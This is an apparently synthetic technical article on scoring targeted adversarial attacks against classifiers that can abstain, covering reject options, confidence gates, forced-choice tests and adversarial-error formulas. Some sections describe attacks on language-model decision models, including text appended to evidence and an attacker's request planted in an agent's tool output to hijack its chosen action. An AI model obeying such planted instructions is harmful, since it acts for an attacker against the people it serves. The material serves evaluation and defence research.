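# Targeted adversarial attacks on classifiers that may abstain: measuring them by adversarial error

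## Targeted attacks, forced choice and abstention

A targeted adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a classifier return one particular wrong answer. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it may identify a road sign in a camera image or decide whether an insurer should pay a claim. Some classifiers can also abstain, returning no class and leaving the case to a person or a safe fallback, such as stopping the car. An attack on an abstaining classifier can end in four ways, and the reported success rate depends on which of them the evaluator counts as successes.

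### Scores and probabilities

A typical classifier computes a score for every class, a number with no fixed range, and then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The usual conversion is the softmax function. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of language models that work as classifiers, gives it for $k$ classes with scores $z_1,\ldots,z_k$ in the form

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{l=1}^{k}\exp(z_l/\tau)},$$

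where $\tau > 0$, the temperature, sets how strongly the probabilities favour the highest score. The classifier then returns the most probable class, and many systems take the probability of that class as their confidence in the answer.

Suppose a camera photographs a stop sign and the classifier has three classes: stop, speed limit and give way. At temperature 1, scores of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At temperature 2, the same scores become about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The answer is "stop" both times because the temperature never changes the order of the classes. But a system that requires a confidence of 0.8 would accept the answer only at temperature 1, so a confidence figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the system computes it.

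### Perturbations and their targets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker chooses to make the classifier go wrong. Researchers limit its size by fixing a measure of distance and a maximum. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), an early study of attacks on abstaining classifiers, uses the $L_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. An image has one such number for each pixel and colour, usually a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers often rescale that range to run from 0 to 1, so that one step is 1/255. A maximum $L_\infty$ distance, or radius, of 8/255 then lets the attacker move each number up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all the numbers at once (a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072), and a person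 would usually still see the same picture.

The radius also prevents the attacker from changing which answer is correct. If the attacker could repaint the sign, the classifier would be right to change its answer. Text has no comparable radius, so evaluators have to check whether the edits change the correct answer. For *JevAdvBench*, a benchmark of attacks on language models that choose among fixed answers, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used other language models to review the edits and discard those that did. They kept 5,586 of 7,802 candidates. One attack added options that were meant to be wrong and to differ from the correct one in a single detail. Without the review, its success rate would have been 38.4% instead of 8.3%, largely because the new options often restated the correct answer.

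An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns one wrong class that the attacker chose in advance, the target class. If the target for the stop sign is "speed limit", the answer "give way" is a failure, though it would be a success for an untargeted attack. As an example of a targeted goal, Hu and colleagues give the answer "approve" on a fraudulent claim, where most other wrong answers would earn the fraudster nothing. Within the same limits, a targeted attack can never be easier than an untargeted one, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success.

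### Chow's reject option

The idea that a classifier may decline to answer goes back to machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, used statistical decision theory to choose the rule for reading worn or noisy characters that minimises expected loss, given a loss for each consequence of the machine's decisions. The paper also considered minimising the error rate at a given rejection rate, which does not require a full set of losses. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimum rejection rule and derived a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. The literature calls this a reject option, and rejecting an input means abstaining on it.

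In its simplest form the theory needs two costs. A wrong answer costs $c_e$, a refused one costs $c_r$, and a right answer costs nothing. Highleyman (1962), who credited Chow with the general solution, ordered them $c_e > c_r > 0$. Let $p$ be the probability of the most probable class. Answering has an expected cost of $c_e(1-p)$, while abstaining costs $c_r$ whatever the truth is, so abstaining is cheaper when

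$$p < 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

This is Chow's rule. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. The classifier therefore answers for the stop sign with a probability of 0.84 and abstains on the one with 0.63.

A rejection rule is useful only if the penalty for rejecting is neither too low nor too high. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020), a method for training classifiers that may reject, sets the penalty for an error at 1 and keeps the penalty for a rejection between 0 and 1/2. If rejecting carried no penalty, the classifier could reject every input and incur no loss. At 1/2 or above, it has no reason to reject anything, because with two classes the more probable one is wrong at most half of the time. For $k$ classes, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of $1 - 1/k$.

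The right penalty for a refusal is often unknown, for instance when errors and refusals are measured in different units. One can then cap the error rate among answered inputs and answer as many as possible, or fix the share of inputs to answer and make the fewest errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both formulations lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's model, which assigns penalties to errors and refusals. The classifier answers when the expected loss is below a threshold, abstains when it is above, and if necessary chooses at random when it equals the threshold.

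These results assume that the true probabilities are known. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn that Chow's rule is not appropriate when a model has only estimated its confidence scores from data. Attacks make this problem worse because the adversary looks for inputs on which the estimates are wrong.

### Three ways to abstain

The simplest way to give a classifier a reject option is a confidence threshold. The classifier returns its top class if the probability of that class reaches a threshold $t$, and abstains otherwise. In the notation of Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, with $h(x)$ for the top class and $r(x)$ for its estimated probability,

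$$m(x) = \begin{cases} \text{abstain} & \text{if } r(x) < t,\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A threshold needs no retraining, and the operator can raise it to abstain more often and, ideally, make fewer errors. Laidlaw and Feizi test a related design that uses distance to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, instead of probability. Their baseline attacks every incoming input and abstains if a change within a set radius is enough to alter the answer. This takes a lot of computation because even ordinary inputs must be attacked.

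Another design adds an "abstain" class $a$ to the set of real classes $\mathcal{Y}$, so the classifier becomes a function $f:\mathbb{R}^d \to \mathcal{Y}\cup\{a\}$, where $\mathbb{R}^d$ is the space of inputs. The network divides probability among the real classes and $a$, and has to learn when to abstain. Laidlaw and Feizi train such a network with a loss that is low on perturbed inputs if either the correct class or $a$ has high probability, but low on unperturbed inputs only if the correct class does.

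The remaining design is a separate detector, which examines the input and decides whether to release an answer. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a rejector that shares no information with the classifier can be added to any existing one. The drawback is that it cannot learn from the classifier's mistakes, so people mostly use it to catch inputs unlike the training data, and seldom to catch inputs that fall between two classes. The designs overlap. One detector that Laidlaw and Feizi describe classifies an image before and after smoothing and flags it if the two answers differ, so it depends heavily on the classifier. Kato and colleagues use a separate rejection function but train it together with the classifier.

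### Four outcomes of a targeted attack

When an evaluator runs a targeted attack on an abstaining classifier, each attacked input ends in exactly one of these outcomes:

- C: the classifier returns the correct class.
- A: the classifier abstains.
- T: the classifier returns the target class.
- W: the classifier returns some other wrong class.

The letters also stand for the shares of attacked inputs with each outcome, so $C + A + T + W = 1$.

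In the stop sign example, the target is "speed limit" and the temperature is 1. A perturbation changes the scores for "stop", "speed limit" and "give way" from 4, 2 and 1 to 3, 3.5 and 1, which gives probabilities of about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. A classifier that must answer returns "speed limit", so the outcome is T. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the classifier abstains and the outcome is A. The attacker would have to raise the "speed limit" score much higher to get T. If the perturbation had instead raised the probability of "give way" to 0.9, the outcome would be W under either rule.

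W can be a large share. Hu and colleagues tested an open model called CLM v0.1 against two families of attack that mostly aimed at a chosen answer. The two families flipped 54.4% and 48.9% of the model's correct decisions, but the targeted success rate against it was only 24.3%.

A forced choice is a test in which the classifier must return one of the classes offered, so $A = 0$ and $C + T + W = 1$. If the classifier abstains using a confidence threshold, forced choice assigns each input it would have abstained on to its highest-scoring class, so none of C, T and W can decrease for the same perturbed inputs. With only two classes, W is also zero because the only wrong class is the target. Then $T = 1 - C$, which is the error rate on attacked inputs, and targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent.

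| Classes | Classifier may abstain | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | $C + A + T + W = 1$ | $C + T + W = 1$ |
| Two | $C + A + T = 1$ | $C + T = 1$ |

The shares also depend on which inputs the evaluator attacks. Hu and colleagues count only questions that the model answers correctly before the attack, so the attack caused every wrong answer they count. If an evaluator attacks every input, T and W will include some mistakes the classifier would have made anyway.

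### Natural error, coverage and selective risk

Natural error is the share of unattacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. Laidlaw and Feizi define it this way so that a classifier cannot achieve a low natural error by abstaining on every input. The part of natural error that comes from abstention alone is the false rejection rate.

Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, which on attacked inputs is $1 - A$. Selective risk is the share of wrong answers among the inputs it answers, here $(T + W)/(1 - A)$, and is undefined if the classifier answers nothing. Their product is $T + W$, the share of attacked inputs that get a wrong answer of any kind, whereas adversarial error for a targeted attack counts only $T$.

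### Decision models and confidence gates

A decision model, also called a typed decision model, is a language model that returns one of a fixed set of answers with probabilities instead of free text. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) defines it as a model that takes a text or data record, a question and a list of options from the caller, and spreads its probability over exactly those options. The best-known example is Jev, which TypeSafe announced on 15 September 2026. According to *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), Jev takes yes/no questions, choices from a closed list and ratings on an ordered scale. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) observes that, for choices from a list, the answer is always one of the options offered, whatever the input. On such questions, a decision model by itself therefore always makes a forced choice, unless the caller includes an option such as "cannot tell"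 in the list.

Most abstention happens one step later, in the service that uses the model. A confidence gate is a rule that acts on an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Hu and colleagues cite a banking example from TypeSafe's documentation that executes a transfer above a confidence of 0.9 and defers below 0.5. The number at the gate need not be the top probability. For Jev's choices among $K$ options, *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the documented confidence as

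$$c = \frac{\max_k p_k - 1/K}{1 - 1/K},$$

which is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. On this scale a gate at 0.8 asks for a top probability of 0.9 with two options, 0.85 with four and 0.82 with ten.

Hu and colleagues measured Jev behind a gate at 0.8, on questions it had answered correctly and confidently before the attack. When they sent the unchanged questions again, 99.4% of the answers stayed above the gate and none of those was wrong. Under attack, coverage fell to 58.7% and selective risk rose to 23.5%. In the letters above, A is 41.3%, T and W together are 13.8%, and C is the remaining 44.9%. The test pools targeted and untargeted attacks, so these figures don't show how the 13.8% divides between T and W. The attacks harm the service in both of the ways that Chow weighed, because the service executes 13.8% of the attacked requests wrongly and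 a person has to handle another 41.3%.

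## Deciding whether the classifier may abstain

Before running an attack, an evaluator has to decide whether the classifier may abstain during the test. This decision can change the reported success of a targeted attack severalfold, because a classifier that must always output a class will sometimes output the target class with little evidence for it.

### Losing the true class and gaining the target

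A perturbation can produce the target answer by removing evidence for the true class or by creating evidence for the target. In the stop sign example, the scores are 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "give way". If a perturbation lowers only the "stop" score, to 1.9, the probabilities become about 0.40, 0.44 and 0.16. The image looks no more like a speed limit sign than before, but a classifier that must answer returns "speed limit" because its score is now 0.1 higher than the score for "stop". If a different perturbation raises only the "speed limit" score, to 6, the probability of "speed limit" becomes about 0.88.

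One perturbation of a stop sign image might sharply lower the "stop" score without raising the "speed limit" score, while another raises the "speed limit" score. Both count as successes if the classifier must choose a label. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the classifier abstains on the first and returns "speed limit" only on the second.

The threshold is an imperfect filter because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If a perturbation lowered the scores for "stop" and "give way" to −2, "speed limit" would reach a probability of 0.96 even though its own score stayed at 2. But an attack has to change the scores much more to reach that probability than to make "speed limit" the top class, which is all it needs when the classifier can't abstain.

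### The forced-choice formula

Let $C$, $A$, $T$ and $W$ again be the shares of the four outcomes when the classifier may abstain. Now take the same perturbed inputs and require an answer to each. Assume that every input that already had an answer keeps it. Then only the abstentions change. Let $q$ be the share of them that fall on the target class, with the rest going to the correct class or to other wrong classes. The share of target answers under forced choice is

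$$T_{\text{forced}} = T + qA.$$

Since $q$ lies between 0 and 1, forced choice never reports less than $T$ or more than $T + A$.

The assumption holds exactly for a classifier with a confidence threshold, and also if the evaluator switches off a separate detector without changing the classifier. It can fail if the evaluator retrains a network without its "abstain" class, or if the answers come from people or language models, because they may weigh the other options differently when "cannot tell" is on the list. The formula also uses the same inputs whether or not the classifier may abstain. An attacker who knows that the classifier must answer can stop as soon as the target class scores highest, and would therefore produce different inputs.

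To see how much it matters whether the classifier may abstain, suppose two attacks each perturb 100 images and the classifier has two options, the correct class and the target. When it has to answer, the images it would have abstained on split evenly between the two, so $q = 1/2$.

| | Target | Correct | Abstain | Target under forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 10 + 40 = 50 |
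| Attack 2 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60 + 15 = 75 |

Attack 2 looks one and a half times as strong as Attack 1 under forced choice, but six times as strong (60 against 10) when the classifier may abstain. Most of Attack 1's forced-choice score comes from guesses. Painting every image black would also score 50 under forced choice if the classifier would otherwise abstain on all of them and its guesses split evenly.

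An evaluator can't recover $T$ from the forced-choice score alone. A score of 50 could equally come from 50 confident target answers, 50 correct answers and no abstentions. Also, $q$ may differ between attacks. If the target were the top class on every image where Attack 1 caused an abstention, its $q$ would be 1 and its forced-choice score 90. If $q$ were still 1/2 for Attack 2, Attack 1 would rank higher under forced choice, by 90 to 75. If the classifier uses a threshold to abstain, the evaluator can easily measure $T$, $A$ and $q$ in one run by letting it abstain and logging its top class each time, and can then report both results.

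### Forced choice with hurried people

There is no such log for human subjects, which makes forced-choice results harder to interpret. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether attacks built against neural networks also affect people. The 38 subjects saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random noise, and then pressed one of two buttons. The two classes in a session were cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The short exposure made people err even on clean images, so a small additional effect from the attack could show up in their accuracy.

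The researchers computed each perturbation to make ten networks return the other class of the pair. Its $L_\infty$ size was 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, large enough for people to notice but generally too small to mislead someone with unlimited time. As a control, they flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept the amount of noise the same but meant it no longer lined up with the image. The upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks not used to build the attack, while the upside-down ones changed at most 1.5% of the answers.

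People were less accurate with the upright perturbation too, though by no means all of them:

| Pair | People tested | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than with the perturbation upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider and snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, present this experiment again as the first in a longer series. The 95% confidence interval for the average increase in errors over the upside-down control is 4 to 9 percentage points. They also explain why the experiment doesn't establish a targeted effect. A person who can only answer "cat" or "dog" can't report seeing some third thing, and may press "dog" because the image has become a poorer picture of a cat. The upright perturbation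 might also cover details that distinguish the two animals, which the upside-down one would miss. When 50 other people did the cat and dog task without a time limit, they still made more errors with the upright perturbation, 13.5% against 8.9%. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the original effect may come from the perturbation covering these details.

Elsayed and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem with a condition in which neither option was correct. For example, they might perturb an image of an airplane towards "dog", using a slightly larger perturbation of 40, and ask people whether it showed a cat or a dog. If the perturbation only destroys information, people should choose the target half of the time, because damage to the airplane doesn't favour "dog" over "cat". They chose it significantly more often than that in all three pairs. The preference was strongest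 for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables, and it was significant among the quickest third of responses but not the slowest third.

In the notation above, $C$ is zero in this condition. A person who could have answered "neither" would probably have done so on most trials, which would put $A$ near 1 and $T$ near 0. The measured preference is then roughly $q$, and a value above 1/2 means that people pick up some information about the target from the perturbation. This is a real finding that the upside-down control alone could not have supplied. But it doesn't show how often people would call the airplane a dog if they were free to decline. A slight lean towards "dog" on every trial would give the same average as a firm impression of a dog on a few trials and even guessing on the rest.

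### Two versions of the same image

Veerabadran and colleagues later used smaller perturbations, between 2 and 16 on the same scale, and gave people unlimited time. They showed two altered versions of one photograph side by side and asked, for example, which version of an omelette looked more like a cat. The photograph's real content could not decide the answer, because both versions shared it.

In their most informative design, they perturbed the two versions towards different targets, such as "dog" and "bottle". In some blocks of trials people had to choose the more dog-like image, and in others the more bottle-like one. Their choices shifted with the question, in the direction the networks predicted, so they were not merely picking the more distorted image, which would have been the same one under both questions. Across 389 participants and all four perturbation sizes, the preference exceeded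 chance by 5 to 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

At the smallest perturbation, people chose the predicted image on 52% of trials, and a network that had not been used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%. Guessing narrows the gap between these figures. If both always choose the predicted image when they detect a difference and otherwise guess evenly, then people detect a difference on 4% of trials (0.04 + 0.96/2 = 0.52) and the network on about 71%. People surely don't follow this rule exactly, and inattention would also pull their figure towards 50%, but the calculation gives an idea of how small an effect a forced choice can detect.

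The forced comparison tests whether people and networks respond to some of the same faint patterns, and it does this better than an ordinary classification test. Its 52% result is not an attack success rate. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed single perturbed images and asked what was in them, people made relatively few errors even at a perturbation of 16. By that measure, the attack would have failed almost completely.

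### How the options on offer change the result

More options reduce the share of guesses that land on the target, but they don't remove the ambiguity. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), people saw an image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. The researchers designed the perturbations using networks they had trained to resist small changes. At the largest budget they report, an $L_2$ distance of 30 (the square root of the summed squared changes), about 90% of the answers did not name the original animal. Random guessing among nine options would miss it 89% of the time. So the figure shows that people lost the original category, but not whether they saw another one in its place. The study tests changes towards a chosen category with a separate set of images, which is the right way to find out.

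The choice of wrong options matters as much as their number. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) showed 200 people ten synthetic patterns that resemble no familiar object but that a network classifies with over 99% confidence. Each image came with four labels, one of which was the network's. For half of the people, the other three labels were drawn at random from a longer list, and these people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. For the other half, the researchers picked labels that shared a visible feature with the image, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for an orange curve that the network classified as a volcano. Agreement with the network fell to 28.5%.

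The images were the same in both groups, so the alternatives alone accounted for the difference. In the formula, $q$ therefore depends on the list as well as the attack. An evaluator who offers one plausible target among absurd alternatives will get a high forced-choice score from people who would have called the image meaningless.

Zhou and Firestone (2019) claimed in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will classify such images. In two of their experiments, people chose among 48 labels, and about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the agreement image by image and found that participants matched the network on about 10% of images on average, compared with 2% for guessing. The 90% figure counted everyone with two or more matches out of 48, plus half of those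 with exactly one, and random guessing would score about 45% by that method. Participants therefore agreed with the network more often than chance but disagreed with it on most images.

### When to require an answer

Despite these problems, an evaluator can have a good reason to require an answer, because a classifier could otherwise pass the test by abstaining. Laidlaw and Feizi point out that always abstaining reduces adversarial error to zero but raises natural error to 100%.

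In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against model inversion. In this attack, someone queries a face classifier many times, adjusting an artificial image after each answer, and tries to arrive at a face typical of one person in the training data. The defence classifies many noisy copies of each query and returns the majority vote. Classifiers of this kind often abstain when the vote is too close, but Jin and colleagues made theirs always return a label so that the attack couldn't fail just because the classifier refused to answer. With 100 noisy copies per query, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 21%, and the classifier was still 98.4% accurate. With the strongest noise, the success rate fell to 4%, but the classifier lost more accuracy.

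The same researchers allowed abstention when they measured certified robustness, a guarantee that the answer stays the same for every input within some distance $R$. They calculate

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\overline{p}_B)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\underline{p}_A$ is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading class, $\overline{p}_B$ is an upper bound for any other class, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If $\underline{p}_A$ doesn't exceed $\overline{p}_B$, there is no positive distance to certify, and the classifier abstains. To return a label anyway and count it among the certified answers would overstate the guarantee.

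In their test on medical insurance records, abstentions rose from 0.09% to 8.12% as $\sigma$ went from 0.1 to 1.0 with 1,000 noisy copies per record. With 5,000 copies, the range was 0.03% to 3.63%. Some of the abstentions therefore came from using too few samples, and the operator could have avoided them with more computation. A test that forced the classifier to choose a class would not have shown this.

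The argument for requiring an answer is stronger for model inversion than for a targeted attack on a deployed system. An inversion attacker wants information about the training data, and can do harm even if no one acts on the classifier's answers. In a targeted attack on a car or an insurer, the harm comes when the system acts on the wrong answer. An abstention that prevents the action is therefore part of the defence, and a test that forbids abstaining measures the classifier without that safeguard. Such a test can still be useful, for instance to check whether a new training method has made the underlying classifier harder to fool before a threshold is chosen. Reporting natural error as well is enough to expose a classifier that abstains on every input.

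### Matching the test to the deployment

A test meant to support a claim about a deployed system's safety should handle uncertain inputs the way that system would. If the system acts on the top class regardless of confidence, the test should force a choice, because allowing abstention would make the system look safer than it is. This applies to a decision model with a closed answer list unless the service checks the model's confidence before acting on its answer.

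In some systems, an abstention can still give the attacker the outcome they wanted. For example, a mail filter might deliver every message it can't classify. A spammer, whose target class is "legitimate", then benefits as much from an abstention as from a target answer. Let $q$ be the share of abstentions that the system's fallback turns into the outcome the attacker wanted. The attacker's success rate is then $T + qA$. For the mail filter, $q$ is 1, so the success rate is $T + A$. For a car that comes to a controlled stop when the attacker wanted it to drive on, $q$ is 0 and only $T$ counts.

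Where a person takes over, $q$ is the rate at which that person makes the mistake the attacker wanted. If reviewers wrongly approved 5% of the cases in the invented example, Attack 1 would succeed on 14 of 100 images and Attack 2 on 61.5. Such a low rate is plausible if reviewers have time, but less so if they have a long queue and only two possible answers. Those conditions are close to the ones Elsayed and colleagues chose because people make mistakes in them. New information helps more than a second look at the same image. Laidlaw and Feizi give the example of a medical model that responds to a suspected attack by asking for further tests, whose results an altered scan can't affect. The burden of abstentions also depends on who handles them, since Attack 1 sends 80 of 100 cases to the reviewer.

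Retries matter as well. Suppose that an abstention leaves the attacker free to try again, while any answer settles the matter. If every attempt has the same chances and is independent of the others, the probability of reaching the target within $n$ attempts is

$$T\,(1 + A + A^2 + \cdots + A^{n-1}) = T\,\frac{1 - A^n}{1 - A}.$$

With three attempts, the success rate of Attack 1 rises from 10% to 24%, and that of Attack 2 from 60% to 83%. With unlimited attempts, the rates approach $T/(1-A)$, which is 50% for Attack 1 and 86% for Attack 2. With only two options, this limit equals the selective risk. Retries without penalty can therefore undo much of the protection that abstention gave against Attack 1.

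Real attempts are seldom independent. Many classifiers always return the same result for the same input, so the attacker has to change the input, and an image that caused one abstention may well cause another. But an attacker can also learn from each response. The inversion attack that Jin and colleagues tested uses only changes in the returned label, and in another of their experiments an attacker needed at most 100 queries per record to find the range of ages consistent with a "high-risk" label. If the deployed system allows repeated queries, the evaluator should give the test attacker the same number of attempts and count a success if any of them reaches the target. If the first abstention passes the case to a person and prevents further attempts, the evaluator should allow only one attempt per input.

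## Adversarial error and the other ways to score an attack

An evaluator has to reduce the outcomes of an attack, one for each input, to a score. In a hypothetical attack on 1,000 inputs, 400 end in the correct class, 350 in an abstention, 150 in the target class and 100 in another wrong class. The attack's success rate is 15% if only inputs that end in the target class count, and 60% if every input that doesn't end in the correct class counts. Both measures are common. The 15% is the adversarial error, which is usually the best headline figure for a targeted attack on a classifier that may abstain.

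### The 2019 definition

Laidlaw and Feizi define adversarial error as the share of inputs that an attacker can perturb so that the classifier gives a wrong answer and doesn't abstain. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of inputs $x$ with their true classes $y$, let $\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)$ be the set of perturbed inputs within radius $\epsilon$ of $x$, and let $a$ stand for abstaining. Then

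$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(\tilde{x})\neq y \,\wedge\, f(\tilde{x})\neq a\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the output is neither the true class nor "abstain", and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 1 if at least one allowed perturbation produces such an output, even if the classifier abstains on all the others. The expectation averages this maximum over the inputs.

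Nobody can try every perturbation of an image, so in practice evaluators estimate the maximum by running an attack. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, take $N$ test inputs, perturb each one once to get $\tilde{x}_i$, and compute

$$\hat{e}_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f(\tilde{x}_i)\neq y_i \,\wedge\, f(\tilde{x}_i)\neq a\}.$$

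This estimate counts an input as safe if the attack misses a perturbation that would have worked, so it is a lower bound on the formal quantity. The gap can be large. Laidlaw and Feizi ran six attacks on each of their classifiers and counted an input as an error if any of them succeeded. For one classifier of small colour photographs, the individual attacks gave adversarial errors between 13.5% and 30.1%, but the six together gave 35.8%.

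### From any wrong class to one target

Both formulas count every wrong class, so they give what is best called the any-wrong-class adversarial error. For a targeted attack, let $t$ be the target class for input $x$, with $t \neq y$. The attack now succeeds only if $f(\tilde{x}) = t$. Since $t$ is neither the true class nor "abstain", this one condition replaces the other two:

$$\mathcal{R}_{t}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(\tilde{x}) = t\}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f(\tilde{x}_i) = t_i\}.$$

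The estimate on the right is the share $T$ of attacked inputs that end in the target class.

With two classes, the targeted and any-wrong-class versions coincide, since $W$ is then zero. This is the case in the theoretical part of Al Makdah and colleagues' work, but not in their experiment on handwritten digits, which has ten classes. With three or more classes, the two estimates agree in a given run only if no input ends in a different wrong class ($W = 0$). The two formal versions agree only if every input that the attacker can push into some wrong class can also be pushed into the target. Otherwise, for any fixed rule that assigns a target to each input,

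$$\mathcal{R}_t(f) \;\le\; \mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f),$$

and the difference is the share of inputs where the attacker can get a wrong answer but not the desired one.

That share depends on the target. In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried every wrong answer as the target on 240 questions, giving 990 question-target pairs for each of seven decision models. Their attack appends text to the evidence that the model reads. For the two versions of Jev, they could force every wrong answer on about 20% of the questions that the model had first answered correctly. But among the 105 such questions with six or more options, they managed this on only one for the older version and two for the newer. An evaluator who lets the attacker pick the easiest target for each question is measuring any-wrong-class error. Pooling all pairs lets questions with many options dominate the average,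 because a question with nine options contributes eight pairs and a yes/no question only one.

When a system uses a confidence gate, the targeted formula becomes a count of confident target answers. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested Jev in the role of choosing an AI agent's next action, after planting the attacker's request in text that one of the agent's tools had returned. They report a "confident hijack rate", which is

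$$\frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{f^{(r)}(\tilde{x}_i)\in S_i \,\wedge\, c_i^{(r)}\geq 0.7\},$$

where $S_i$ is the set of actions the attacker wants, $m$ is the number of times they sent each request, and $c_i^{(r)}$ is the confidence that Jev returned on the $r$-th call. An answer below 0.7 counts as zero but stays in the denominator, exactly as an abstention does in $T$.

Wu and Lim called Jev five times for each case because it may answer the same request differently each time. With the plain version of the attack and no confidence threshold, Jev chose the attacker's action in 51 of 2,550 calls, or 2.0%. Wu and Lim also counted the cases in which Jev chose that action in at least three of the five calls, which were 11 of 510, or 2.2%. The difference is small here, but it could be large for a model whose answers varied on many requests.

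### Accuracy under attack and rates among answered inputs

Accuracy under attack is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier still answers correctly. Its complement counts abstentions as failures along with wrong answers. The worst-case form of that complement is the standard robust error, which Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, write as

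$$R_\epsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(\tilde{x})\neq y\}.$$

This definition differs from the 2019 one only in omitting the condition $f(\tilde{x})\neq a$, so a perturbation that causes an abstention counts as much as one that causes a wrong answer.

Selective risk leaves abstentions out of both the numerator and the denominator. So does the target rate among answered inputs, which is the probability that an answer is the target class, given that the classifier answered at all. In terms of the outcome shares $C$, $A$, $T$ and $W$, the invented run scores as follows:

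| Measure | Formula | Invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | $C$ | 40% |
| Failure rate with abstentions counted | $A + T + W$ | 60% |
| Any-wrong-class adversarial error | $T + W$ | 25% |
| Adversarial error | $T$ | 15% |
| Coverage | $1 - A$ | 65% |
| Selective risk | $(T + W)/(1 - A)$ | 38.5% |
| Target rate among answered inputs | $T/(1 - A)$ | 23.1% |

All of these figures come from one attack aimed at the target class. An attacker who wanted any wrong answer, or who would have accepted an abstention, would have chosen different perturbations and probably done better than 25% or 60%. So a single run can fill the whole table, but a worst-case estimate of another measure requires an attack built for that measure.

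### Robust error with detection

None of the measures above depends on what the classifier does before the attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, puts both in one figure, the robust error (or "robust risk") with detection:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y \,\vee\, f(\tilde{x})\notin\{y,a\}\}.$$

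Adversarial error is the percentage of inputs for which the classifier is wrong or abstains on the unperturbed version, or gives a wrong answer under some perturbation. Abstaining is therefore an error on clean inputs but not on perturbed ones, and a classifier that abstains on everything has an adversarial error of 100%.

To compute this for the invented run, the evaluator has to know how the same 1,000 inputs fared before the attack. Suppose the classifier answered 800 of them correctly, abstained on 120 and got 80 wrong:

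| Before the attack | Correct after | Abstain after | Target after | Other wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 260 | 100 | 40 | 800 |
| Abstain | 0 | 90 | 30 | 0 | 120 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 400 | 350 | 150 | 100 | 1,000 |

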